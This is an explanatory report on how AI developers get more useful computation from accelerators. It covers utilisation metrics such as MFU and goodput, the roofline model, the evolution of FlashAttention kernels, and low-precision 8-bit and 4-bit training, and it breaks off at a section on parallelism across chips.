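# Getting More AI Capability from the Same Chips: Utilisation, Data Movement and Shared Clusters

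## From chips owned to useful operations

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large developer may have hundreds of thousands of them but uses only part of their capacity. Chips sit idle while data travels from memory or other chips, while technicians replace a failed part, or when no job is ready to run. Engineers work hard to recover this capacity, since a recovered chip-hour does the same work as a bought one. Developers can use it to train a larger model, run more experiments or let a finished model reason for longer. How much of AI's growth comes from this effort is disputed. Much of the effort may only keep efficiency from falling as clusters get bigger.

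Computing work is measured in operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions. A chip's peak rate is the most operations per second (FLOP/s) that its specification allows at a given precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Fewer bits allow a higher rate. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has 132 processing units called streaming multiprocessors. Each can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these figures gives 989 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the published specification, as Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues show in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026).

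Memory bandwidth, the other number that matters on a specification sheet, is how many bytes per second a chip can move between its main memory and its arithmetic units. The H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The chips pass text through the model in small pieces called tokens (the forward pass), compare its predictions with the real text, and work backwards through the model to adjust each parameter. Inference means running the finished model, and needs only the forward pass. A training run is a large, predictable job that can keep the same chips busy for weeks, whereas the inference workload depends on when users send requests and how fast they expect answers.

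### The identity

The useful work that a stock of chips does is a product of six factors:

useful operations = chips × peak rate × time × availability × allocation rate × MFU

Availability is the share of chips in working order. The allocation rate is the share of working chips assigned to a job, whether or not the job uses them well. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations the model strictly requires, divided by the number the assigned chips could have done at peak rate in the same time.

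Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100, for 90 days.

| Factor | Value | Operations remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × peak rate × time | 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Availability | 0.95 | 7.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Allocation rate | 0.90 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| MFU | 0.40 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The cluster does about a third of the useful operations it theoretically could. If engineers raise MFU from 0.40 to 0.50, it does 3.3 × 10²⁵ useful operations, a quarter more than before. To get the same gain by adding hardware, the developer would need 2,500 more chips and the power and buildings to run them.

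Because the factors multiply, a 10% improvement in any of them has the same effect, but some have more room to improve. Perfect availability would add only 5% in this example and full allocation 11%, while MFU could in principle rise to two and a half times its current level. The practical limit is lower. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, recent NVIDIA chips usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak, and TPUs about 95%. At 80–85%, better software could at most roughly double the example cluster's MFU.

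Operators track the allocation rate under various names. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a scheduler built at the Chinese company ZTE, lists "GPU Allocation Ratio" first among its metrics. The rate falls short of 100% partly because a distributed training job cannot start until all the chips it needs are free at the same time, so chips can sit unassigned while jobs queue for them.

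Goodput is the share of time or capacity that produces progress which the developer keeps, excluding failures, restarts and repeated work. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, apply the idea to Google's own TPUs, as a product of three ratios:

- Scheduling goodput is the chip-time during which jobs have all their chips at once, divided by the total chip-time of the fleet.
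- Runtime goodput is the chip-time that yields saved progress, divided by the chip-time during which jobs had all their chips. Work done after the last saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, and before a failure does not count.
- Program goodput is the time that the job's arithmetic would take at peak rate, divided by the time it took.

Scheduling goodput combines availability and allocation, and program goodput is close to MFU. The six-part identity has no separate factor for runtime goodput, so its MFU must be an average over all assigned time, including stalls and restarts, with repeated steps counted once. Published MFU figures often describe only steady running. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining of a recent language model, but 18% when the average includes the slow steps after each restart. If the identity uses a steady-state figure,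 it also needs runtime goodput as a factor.

### Counting the operations a model requires

Google researchers introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. MFU is the observed throughput, in tokens per second, divided by the throughput that the same chips would reach if they ran at peak rate and did only the required forward and backward passes.

That calls for a count of required operations, and the usual one is a rule of thumb. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations. The backward pass needs about twice as many, because it works out corrections both for the parameters and for the intermediate values between layers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore put the cost at about 6N per training token.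 For a whole run:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, the example cluster's 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations could train a model of 200 billion parameters on about 22 trillion tokens. With MFU at 0.50, the same 90 days would be enough for about 28 trillion. The rule can also be used to calculate MFU from a training log. A model of 70 billion parameters needs 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second could process at most 2,380 tokens per second. If it processes 950, MFU is 40%.

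Teams differ in which parameters they count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, while DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. The choice matters mostly for small models. Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, need a larger correction. For these, the right N is the number of parameters active for each token, as in the *Beam* report.

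The rule also omits part of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. PaLM's full formula, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) writes out, adds a term to the 6N:

operations per token = 6N + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

In a model of standard proportions, the ratio of the extra term to 6N is the sequence length divided by six times the width. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. At a width of 8,192, the extra term is a sixth of 6N for sequences of 8,192 tokens and 2.7 times 6N for sequences of 131,072 tokens. *Beam* leaves the term out, which is reasonable because it came to about 2% in that setup. But two teams with different conventions could report quite different MFUs for the same long-context run.

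Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU), a further source of confusion, counts every operation the chip performs, including work the model does not strictly require, which is mainly recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and for a large model these may not fit in memory. Engineers can discard them and recalculate them when needed, which adds up to one extra forward pass. With a full extra pass, the chip performs about 8N operations per token, of which 6N count towards MFU.

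In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) show how far MFU and HFU can differ. Training a model of 530 billion parameters on 2,240 NVIDIA A100 chips with full recomputation gave an MFU of 42.1%. They then spread the intermediate results across chips and recomputed only those that take much memory but little arithmetic. MFU rose to 54.2%, and training ran 29% faster. HFU hardly changed, going from about 56% (by the 8-to-6 ratio) to about 55%, because it also counts repeated operations, which made up a quarter of the chips' work under full recomputation.

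### What monitoring tools measure

Most dashboards show a percentage labelled "GPU utilisation", which has little to do with MFU. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the manual for the software interface that supplies the number, defines it as the share of the last sampling period during which at least one kernel was running. A kernel is a program that runs one computation on the chip. The percentage is the same whether the kernel occupies the whole chip or a small part of it, and even if it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

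Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* with a program that loops forever on a chosen number of an A100's 108 streaming multiprocessors. A job that keeps just one of them busy can register as 100% utilisation. They then recorded a finer counter, the share of multiprocessors active, ten times a second on a Princeton cluster of 319 GPUs in autumn 2024. It averaged 29%, although the typical job that needed several GPUs waited two days in the queue. A university cluster with many small scientific jobs is a poor guide to utilisation at an AI company, but the measuring error would be the same in both. Even the finer counter overstates useful work, because a multiprocessor can be active without doing much arithmetic.

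MFU is hard to collect across a company because each team has to add the calculation to its own training code. When NVIDIA reviewed its large internal clusters, only about 20% of workloads included it. Pedersen and colleagues report that training MFU in that review averaged about 20% over two weeks, against the 35–50% they consider healthy. Some of the reported values were also wrong. One job on 288 GPUs appeared to be among the best in the fleet with an MFU of 54%, but the corrected figure was 18%. The calculation had used lists of 2,048 numbers as the input to the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, when the model first compressed these lists to 512 numbers.

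Their remedy uses counters in the chip and needs no change to the training code. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA chips do in dedicated circuits called tensor cores. The monitoring system reads the fraction of clock cycles in which these circuits are active and multiplies it by the current clock speed as a fraction of the maximum. The result, which they call overall FLOP utilisation, covers every job on the fleet. On a robotics run using 256 GPUs it was suspiciously low, and engineers found a leftover debugging option that made the chips wait for checks on ordinary processors. Removing the option raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5.

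The counter-based figure was usually within a few percentage points of the true one on isolated matrix multiplications. The match was looser on real training jobs, where its correlation with reported MFU was 0.53 across 608 jobs. The correlation reaches the 0.78 in the paper's abstract only after excluding 82 jobs whose software had miscounted, which is fair because those errors were in the reported MFU. The paper's correction for a video model is harder to accept. The model's reported MFU was 26%, while the counters showed 34%. Engineers closed the gap by adding recomputed work to the reported number, which raised it to 33%. But 26% was already correct by PaLM's definition of MFU, and the revised 33% is an HFU. Chip counters include both required and repeated work, so operators who rely on them alone will miss the kind of waste that Korthikanti and colleagues removed.

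Precision also complicates comparisons. During one NVIDIA training run on 6,144 GPUs, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit only. The chips did about as many operations per second as before, but MFU went up because it divides that rate by the chips' peak rate, which is lower for 16-bit arithmetic.

### The roofline

A chip that is working, assigned and running required operations can still fall far short of its peak rate, often because data reaches the arithmetic units too slowly. Whether this happens depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations that a computation performs per byte moved from memory. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, the manual for a program that analyses performance on TPUs and GPUs, gives the standard formula:

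attainable rate = min(peak rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, the attainable rate climbs in a straight line as intensity rises, then goes flat at the peak rate, hence the name. A computation on the slope is bandwidth-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed it up, while one on the flat part is compute-bound. The formula assumes that the chip can load data and calculate at the same time. If it had to alternate, the job would take up to twice as long.

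Rubin, the GPU in the systems NVIDIA now sells for large-scale AI, has a 16-bit peak rate of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 208, so a computation needs at least that many operations per byte to reach the peak rate.

When a chip multiplies a batch of tokens by a matrix of parameters, that intensity depends on the batch size. Each 16-bit parameter takes two bytes to load, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. As long as the batch is small compared with the matrix, the parameters account for nearly all the bytes moved, so the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch. With a single token, Rubin can do at most 19.2 trillion operations per second, under 0.5% of its peak. With 100 tokens it can reach 48%, and with about 208 or more, memory bandwidth no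 longer limits it.

Training usually exceeds this threshold easily, with thousands of tokens per batch. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model can process all the tokens of the user's prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates its answer one token at a time, so the batch contains only one token for each request in progress, and most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle unless the chip serves many users together.

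Lower precision changes the batch size needed to reach the peak rate. Rubin's 8-bit peak rate is 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than four times its 16-bit rate, while the bandwidth stays the same. Each parameter takes one byte instead of two, which doubles the intensity, but the chip still needs about 456 tokens per batch to reach the peak rate, up from 208. A batch of 250 tokens could therefore run at full peak in 16-bit arithmetic but at only 55% of peak in 8-bit. The 8-bit version could still do 2.4 times as many operations per second, so an engineer who chose the precision with the higher MFU would get the slower option.

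For some number formats, vendors' specification sheets list a "sparse" peak rate, which the chip reaches only when a fixed share of the numbers are zeros in a set pattern. For the H100, this is double the ordinary, or dense, rate. The dense rate is the right denominator for calculating utilisation in ordinary training, and using the sparse rate instead halves the result.

The same reasoning holds between chips, with the bandwidth of the network in place of that of the memory.

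### More operations, or fewer needed

Better utilisation gets more operations out of each chip-hour. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) separates the two for inference with a simple fraction:

tokens per second = operations per second ÷ operations per token

Higher utilisation increases the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, while model design can reduce the number of operations each token needs, sometimes lowering utilisation in the process. For example, a conventional model might run at 50% of peak, while a mixture-of-experts model of equal quality needs a quarter of the operations per token but reaches only 30% because each sub-network receives smaller batches. The mixture-of-experts model would still process 2.4 times as many tokens per second on the same chips.

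Forecasters combine both kinds of gain in effective compute, which is the number of physical operations multiplied by how much capability the algorithms get from each one, relative to a baseline year. If today's algorithms reach the same capability with a third of the operations needed in the baseline year, the example cluster's 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations count as 8 × 10²⁵. Raising MFU to 0.50 increases that to 10 × 10²⁵ with the same algorithms.

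It is easy to assign a gain to the wrong one of the two factors. Avoiding recomputation reduces the operations a chip performs, but it counts as a utilisation gain because the model never required those operations. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic leaves the number of operations unchanged and appears in the identity as a higher peak rate, often with a lower MFU. A study that measures algorithmic progress in chip-hours or dollars, instead of operations, will include gains that came from running the chips better.

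## Moving less data inside the chip

An accelerator has several layers of memory. The largest, the main memory, consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Smaller and much faster memories sit on the processor itself, close to the arithmetic units. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, give these figures for the H100:

| Layer | Capacity | Bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) |
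|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| L2 cache, common to the whole chip | 50 MB | 12 |
| Shared memory, one in each of 132 streaming multiprocessors | 228 KB each, about 30 MB in all | 31 in all |

Each multiprocessor also has 256 KB of registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. Shared memory delivers data about nine times as fast as main memory but has less than 1/2,000 of the capacity. A fast kernel therefore loads a piece of data once, does as much work on it as possible, and writes back only the final result.

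Moving less data matters more than it used to because arithmetic has sped up much faster than memory. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), the peak arithmetic rate of server hardware grew 60,000-fold in 20 years (about 73% a year), while the bandwidth of main memory grew 100-fold (about 26% a year) and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 30-fold (about 19% a year). Designers can fit more arithmetic into the same silicon by using special matrix circuits and numbers with fewer bits, but neither adds connections for bringing data into the processor.

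*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in NVIDIA's recent chips. From the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024, the 16-bit peak rate grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold. The last column of the table below gives the arithmetic intensity needed to reach the peak rate.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Operations per byte |
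|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |

Nearly all the widening came with the H100. The B200 kept the ratio about the same and Rubin reduced it, at least for 16-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the ratio is still growing, from about 590 operations per byte on the H100 to 910 on Rubin.

### Kernel fusion

Neural networks include many operations that do very little arithmetic on each number, such as scaling a matrix or setting some entries to zero. If each operation runs as a separate kernel, each kernel reads its input from main memory and writes its output back. Three such operations in a row on a 134 MB matrix move the matrix six times, which takes an H100 about 240 microseconds. A fused kernel reads each number once, applies all three operations while the number is in a register, and writes the result once.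 This takes about 80 microseconds.

Compilers can fuse many simple sequences like this automatically. But in training, a simple fused kernel still has to write the intermediate values to main memory, because the backward pass needs them again (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *FlashAttention*).

### FlashAttention

Attention was harder to fuse. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel with different learned parameters. For N tokens and lists of length d, each head does the following:

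1. It multiplies every query by every key, which gives an N × N matrix of scores.
2. It applies the softmax function to each row: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total. This gives weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies the weights by the values, so that each token's output is a weighted average of the values.

The standard implementation writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back for the last step. With 8,192 tokens, the score matrix has 67 million entries and takes 134 MB at 16 bits, so the two writes and two reads move 537 MB in total. The queries, keys, values and outputs together take only 8.4 MB if d is 128. An H100 needs about 160 microseconds to move the 537 MB but could do the matrix multiplications in 35, so its arithmetic units would be idle most of the time. A layer with 64 heads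 does this 64 times for each sequence.

The softmax makes fusion difficult because every weight depends on the total of its row, and the full matrix is far too big for the on-chip memories. Dao and colleagues solved this by tiling, or cutting the matrices into blocks that fit on the chip. The kernel takes a block of, for example, 128 queries and goes through the keys and values 128 at a time. At each step it computes 16,384 scores (128 × 128), uses them to update the output, and discards them.

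To make this work, the kernel needs a softmax that it can update as new scores arrive. For each row, it keeps the largest score so far (m), the total so far (t) and the output so far (o). Subtracting m from every score before taking the exponential prevents overflow and does not change the final weights. When a new block of scores s and values v arrives, the kernel computes:

new m = max(m, largest s)

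new t = e^(m − new m) × t + sum of e^(s − new m)

new o = e^(m − new m) × o + sum of e^(s − new m) × v

After the last block, the kernel divides o by t. If the first block of a row contains the scores 1 and 3, the maximum m is 3 and the total t is e^(−2) + 1 = 1.135. If the second block contains 5 and 2, m rises to 5. The kernel multiplies the old total by e^(−2), which gives 0.154, and adds 1 + e^(−3), for a new total of 1.203. Computing the softmax over all four scores at once gives the same total.

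In the example with 8,192 tokens, the 134 MB matrix never reaches main memory. The kernel rereads the keys and values for each of the 64 blocks of queries, but they take only 4.2 MB and fit in the L2 cache, so traffic to main memory can come close to the minimum of 8.4 MB. For a chip without such a cache, Dao and colleagues proved that traffic grows in proportion to N²d²/M, where M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory, compared with Nd + N² for the standard method. The saving is large because d² is usually several times smaller than M. They also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory.

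The backward pass needs the attention weights again. FlashAttention stores only the output and the softmax statistics of each row, and recomputes the weights block by block on the chip. Recomputation normally saves memory but takes extra time, as in the 530-billion-parameter run that Korthikanti and colleagues improved. Here it saves time as well, because the chip can recompute a block faster than it can fetch one. In a test on an A100 with the attention of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the number of operations rose by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The result is exact apart from rounding. The memory attention needs grows in proportion to sequence length rather than its square, which made much longer sequences practical.

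### New chips and new bottlenecks

Engineers have had to redesign FlashAttention for each new generation of chips. The table shows the best published 16-bit speeds for the forward pass.

| Kernel | Chip | Trillion FLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 124 | 40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | about 350 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740–840 | 75–85% |
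| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |
| Stashuk and colleagues (2026) | B200 | 1,787 | 79% |

The first version of FlashAttention reached up to 124 trillion operations per second on an A100, about 40% of the chip's peak, while well-tuned matrix multiplication could reach 80–90% (Stanford CRFM, *FlashAttention-2*, 2023). One reason for the gap was the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. An A100 can do 312 trillion matrix operations per second but only 19.5 trillion other operations, so each of the others takes 16 times as long. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) removed some of them, for example by dividing by the row total only once, at the end. It also split each sequence across multiprocessors, because many of them had been idle when a batch contained only a few long sequences. Attention became about twice as fast, and complete training runs of GPT-style models reached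 an MFU of 72%.

On the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak. The chip can load data and multiply matrices while its other circuits do other work, but the kernel ran these steps mostly in sequence and used instructions from the A100 generation. Shah and colleagues had some groups of threads only load data while others calculated.

FlashAttention-3 also computes the exponentials in the softmax at the same time as the matrix multiplications. An H100 can compute 3.9 trillion exponentials per second, about 1/250 of its rate for matrix operations. When d is 128, attention needs one exponential for every 512 matrix operations, so computing the exponentials separately would add about 50% to the time the matrix multiplications take. Instead, two groups of threads take turns, one computing exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. This alone raised the speed from 570 to about 630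 trillion operations per second in one test. The complete kernel reached 740 trillion in the first version of the paper and 840 trillion in the NeurIPS version.

The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, which cannot run the H100's matrix instructions. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the kernel for it. Each multiprocessor in a B200 does twice as many matrix operations per clock cycle as one in an H100, but no more exponentials, and its shared memory is no faster. For a block of 256 queries and 128 keys, Zadouri and colleagues calculated that the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 2,048 cycles. In the backward pass, shared memory is the bottleneck, taking 3,328 cycles against 2,560 for the matrix multiplications.

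FlashAttention-4 computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation on ordinary arithmetic units, which would otherwise be mostly idle. It skips the rescaling in the running softmax unless the maximum has risen enough to change the scale by a factor of 256. It also reduces the load on shared memory by keeping more intermediate results in tensor memory, which Blackwell added next to the matrix circuits. The kernel was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's cuDNN library. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same techniques, and *FlashAttention-4* reports that the latest cuDNN runs at a similar speed.

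*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes the fastest kernel in the table. The kernel subtracts a constant chosen in advance instead of the running maximum, so it never has to rescale anything, and it approximates every exponential with little computation. In the same test, FlashAttention-4 reached 1,583 trillion operations per second. The gain is mostly irrelevant to language models, because the record is for attention in which every token attends to every other, and a language model's tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. For this causal attention, the new kernel was on average 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4 in the forward pass and 8% faster in the backward pass. The record-setting version is also less accurate. Its largest relative error in the gradient of the queries was 1.5%, six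 times that of FlashAttention-4.

NVIDIA's B300 already computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which removes much of the reason for approximating them. Each redesign of an attention kernel takes rare expertise and much trial and error, and developers have begun to use AI agents to search for faster ones, as in *AVO* (2026).

From 2022 to 2026, the best speed in the table rose 14-fold. The chips' peak rate rose 7.2-fold, and the share of it that was used doubled. Nearly all of that gain in utilisation came with FlashAttention-2 in 2023. Later redesigns mostly recovered utilisation that was lost in the move to a new chip. They still mattered a lot, because the old kernel ran only 1.5 times as fast on an H100 as on an A100, although the peak rate had more than tripled.

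### Amdahl's law

A faster attention kernel speeds up only the part of a training run that attention takes up. If a step accounts for a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If attention takes 20% of a run's time and becomes three times as fast, the run takes 86.7% of its original time (80% for everything else and 6.7% for attention), so it is about 15% faster. Even if attention took no time, the run would be only 25% faster.

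The first FlashAttention made GPT-2's attention up to 7.6 times as fast and its training 3 times as fast, but it sped up the training of BERT-large, a Google language model, by only 15%. BERT's sequences were half as long as GPT-2's, at 512 tokens, and the baseline was a heavily tuned run that held the speed record in an industry benchmark.

In PaLM's formula, attention's share of the computation grows with sequence length, so developers who train on long documents gain much more from a better attention kernel. The newest improvements are comparatively small. For causal attention, Stashuk and colleagues' kernel is 5–6% faster than FlashAttention-4 over the forward and backward passes combined, which would speed up a training run by about 1% if attention took 20% of its time.

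### Eight-bit training

Most of the remaining time usually goes to multiplying tokens by matrices of parameters. Engineers already run these multiplications close to the peak rate, so the main way to speed them up is to use shorter numbers. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up less silicon and use less power, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Halving the bits in each number typically doubles the peak rate. It also halves the bytes the chip must store and move.

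Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise and cover a smaller range. The common 16-bit format for training, BF16, has 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision. The 8-bit format E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

Scaling factors make such formats usable. Before rounding, the chip divides a group of numbers by a common factor so that the largest just fits the format, and it multiplies by the same factor afterwards. Suppose the largest number in a group is 0.03. In the 4-bit format, which goes up to 6, the factor is 0.005. A value of 0.011 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.010. If the group also contains an outlier of 3, the factor has to be 0.5, and 0.011 becomes 0.022, which rounds to zero. Using smaller groups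 reduces how many numbers lose precision because of a single outlier.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used small groups to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a separate scaling factor for each group of 128 activations (the intermediate values for a token) and each block of 128 × 128 parameters. Earlier methods used E4M3 in the forward pass and a format with more range but less precision in the backward pass. Small groups let DeepSeek use E4M3 in both passes.

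DeepSeek also had to work around a weakness of its H800 chips, a variant of the H100. To multiply matrices, a chip adds up thousands of products, and in 8-bit mode the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running sum. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernel therefore moves the partial sum to ordinary 32-bit registers after every 128 products and applies the scaling factors there. While one group of threads does this, another keeps the matrix circuits running.

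DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits, including attention, the embeddings, the output layer and the component that chooses experts for each token. It also kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because each training step changes them by amounts too small to register in an 8-bit number. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss (the error in predicting the next token) stayed within 0.25% of its level in 16-bit training.

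Besides speeding up the arithmetic, 8-bit numbers halve the memory needed for the parameters, as Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. DeepSeek also sends some activations between chips in 8-bit form. But its method took a lot of custom engineering. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes this as evidence that earlier 8-bit methods were too unstable to save money, since DeepSeek would otherwise not have needed to write its own kernels. Blackwell chips have since made this work easier by handling the scaling factors for small groups of numbers in hardware.

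### Four-bit training

Blackwell's matrix circuits also support 4-bit numbers. Their peak 4-bit rate is four times the 16-bit rate on the GB200 and six times on the GB300. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) tested whether a model could learn well at this precision. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, has an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers and a 32-bit factor for the whole matrix.

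The recipe limits the effect of rounding errors in two more ways. Before some of the multiplications in the backward pass, the chip mixes the numbers in each group by adding and subtracting them in a fixed pattern, which spreads an outlier across the group. It mixes the other matrix in the same way, so the mixing cancels out in the product. The chip also rounds gradients, the corrections to the parameters, at random. For example, it rounds 2.2 to 3 with 20% probability and to 2 with 80% probability, so the errors average out over many steps.

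NVIDIA trained a model of 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens this way and compared it with an 8-bit run. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training, but the gap grew to slightly over 1.5% at the end. Scores on most benchmarks were close. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse at coding, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, though NVIDIA suspects the difference is partly noise. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last part of the run narrowed the gap in loss.

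In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined NVIDIA's recipe with several newer techniques, chiefly a more accurate way to round gradients without bias. They trained a conventional model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, each on a trillion tokens. The final loss was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for the conventional model and less than 0.81% higher for the mixture-of-experts model. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's original recipe.

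Short trials were a poor guide because the recipes' ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. When the team ran every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4-bit arithmetic, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. NVIDIA had also found that some layers, mostly the last ones, need higher precision. Both teams kept about 15% of the network at 16 bits.

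By Amdahl's law, that 15% limits the overall speedup. If the GB200 does 85% of the multiplications at four times the 16-bit rate and the rest at the 16-bit rate, it finishes them only 2.8 times as fast as it would at 16 bits alone, and at most 38% faster than at 8 bits alone. On the GB300 the advantage over 8 bits is about 70%. Real gains would be smaller, because attention and other steps stay at higher precision. NVIDIA's experiment tested quality, not speed.

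Making up for the lost quality would also take more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly with the 0.05th power of training compute, so closing a 1.5% gap in loss would take about 35% more compute. That would cancel nearly all of the GB200's advantage over 8-bit training but only about half of the GB300's. This is a rough estimate, and the nearly equal benchmark scores suggest that the practical loss of quality is smaller. Still, 4-bit training looks like a modest improvement on 8-bit training, far from the doubling or tripling that the peak rates imply.

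### Which peak rate to divide by

A chip has a different peak rate for each precision, so the same run can have several MFUs. Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion operations per token. If an H100 trained such a model at 1,600 tokens per second, it would do 400 trillion useful operations per second, which is 40% of its 16-bit peak but 20% of its 8-bit peak. In 8-bit mode, FlashAttention-3 reaches nearly 1,200 trillion operations per second. That is 61% of the 8-bit peak, but measuring it against the 16-bit peak would give an impossible 121%.

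For a run that mixes precisions, the consistent denominator is a blended peak rather than the peak for a single precision. The blended peak is the rate the chip would reach if it did each operation at the peak rate for that operation's precision. For a B200 with 85% of its operations at 4 bits and 15% at 16 bits, this is about 6,200 trillion operations per second. A run that achieves 1,800 trillion has an MFU of 29% against the blended peak, compared with 80% against the 16-bit peak and 20% against the 4-bit peak. Developers rarely publish the mix of precisions in enough detail for outsiders to calculate the blended peak. When two runs train the same model at different precisions, it is safer to compare their tokens per second per chip, along with the loss they reach.

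## Splitting one training run across thousands of chips

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy, and 8 for two running averages that guide each adjustment. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so it can hold about 5 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters and needs about 8 TB. One chip would also be too slow. Training Beam on its 23.8 trillion tokens would have taken one of its GB300 chips more than 200 years.

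Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways, and most large runs combine them.

| Form of parallelism | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | When they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model | Gradients, once per step | When each chip has too little work to cover the exchange |
| Tensor | A slice of every matrix | Partial results, several times per layer | At almost every exchange |
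| Pipeline | A few of the layers | Results at the boundary between two groups of layers | While the pipeline fills and empties |
| Expert | A few of the experts | Tokens, on the way to an expert and back | For slow links and for the busiest chip |

The best combination depends on the links between chips. In the racks that Reflection used, NVIDIA's NVLink connects 72 chips, and each can send 900 billion bytes per second to the others. Between racks, each chip can send only 50 billion bytes per second. In older systems, NVLink usually connects just the eight chips of one server.

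### Data parallelism and the fixed batch

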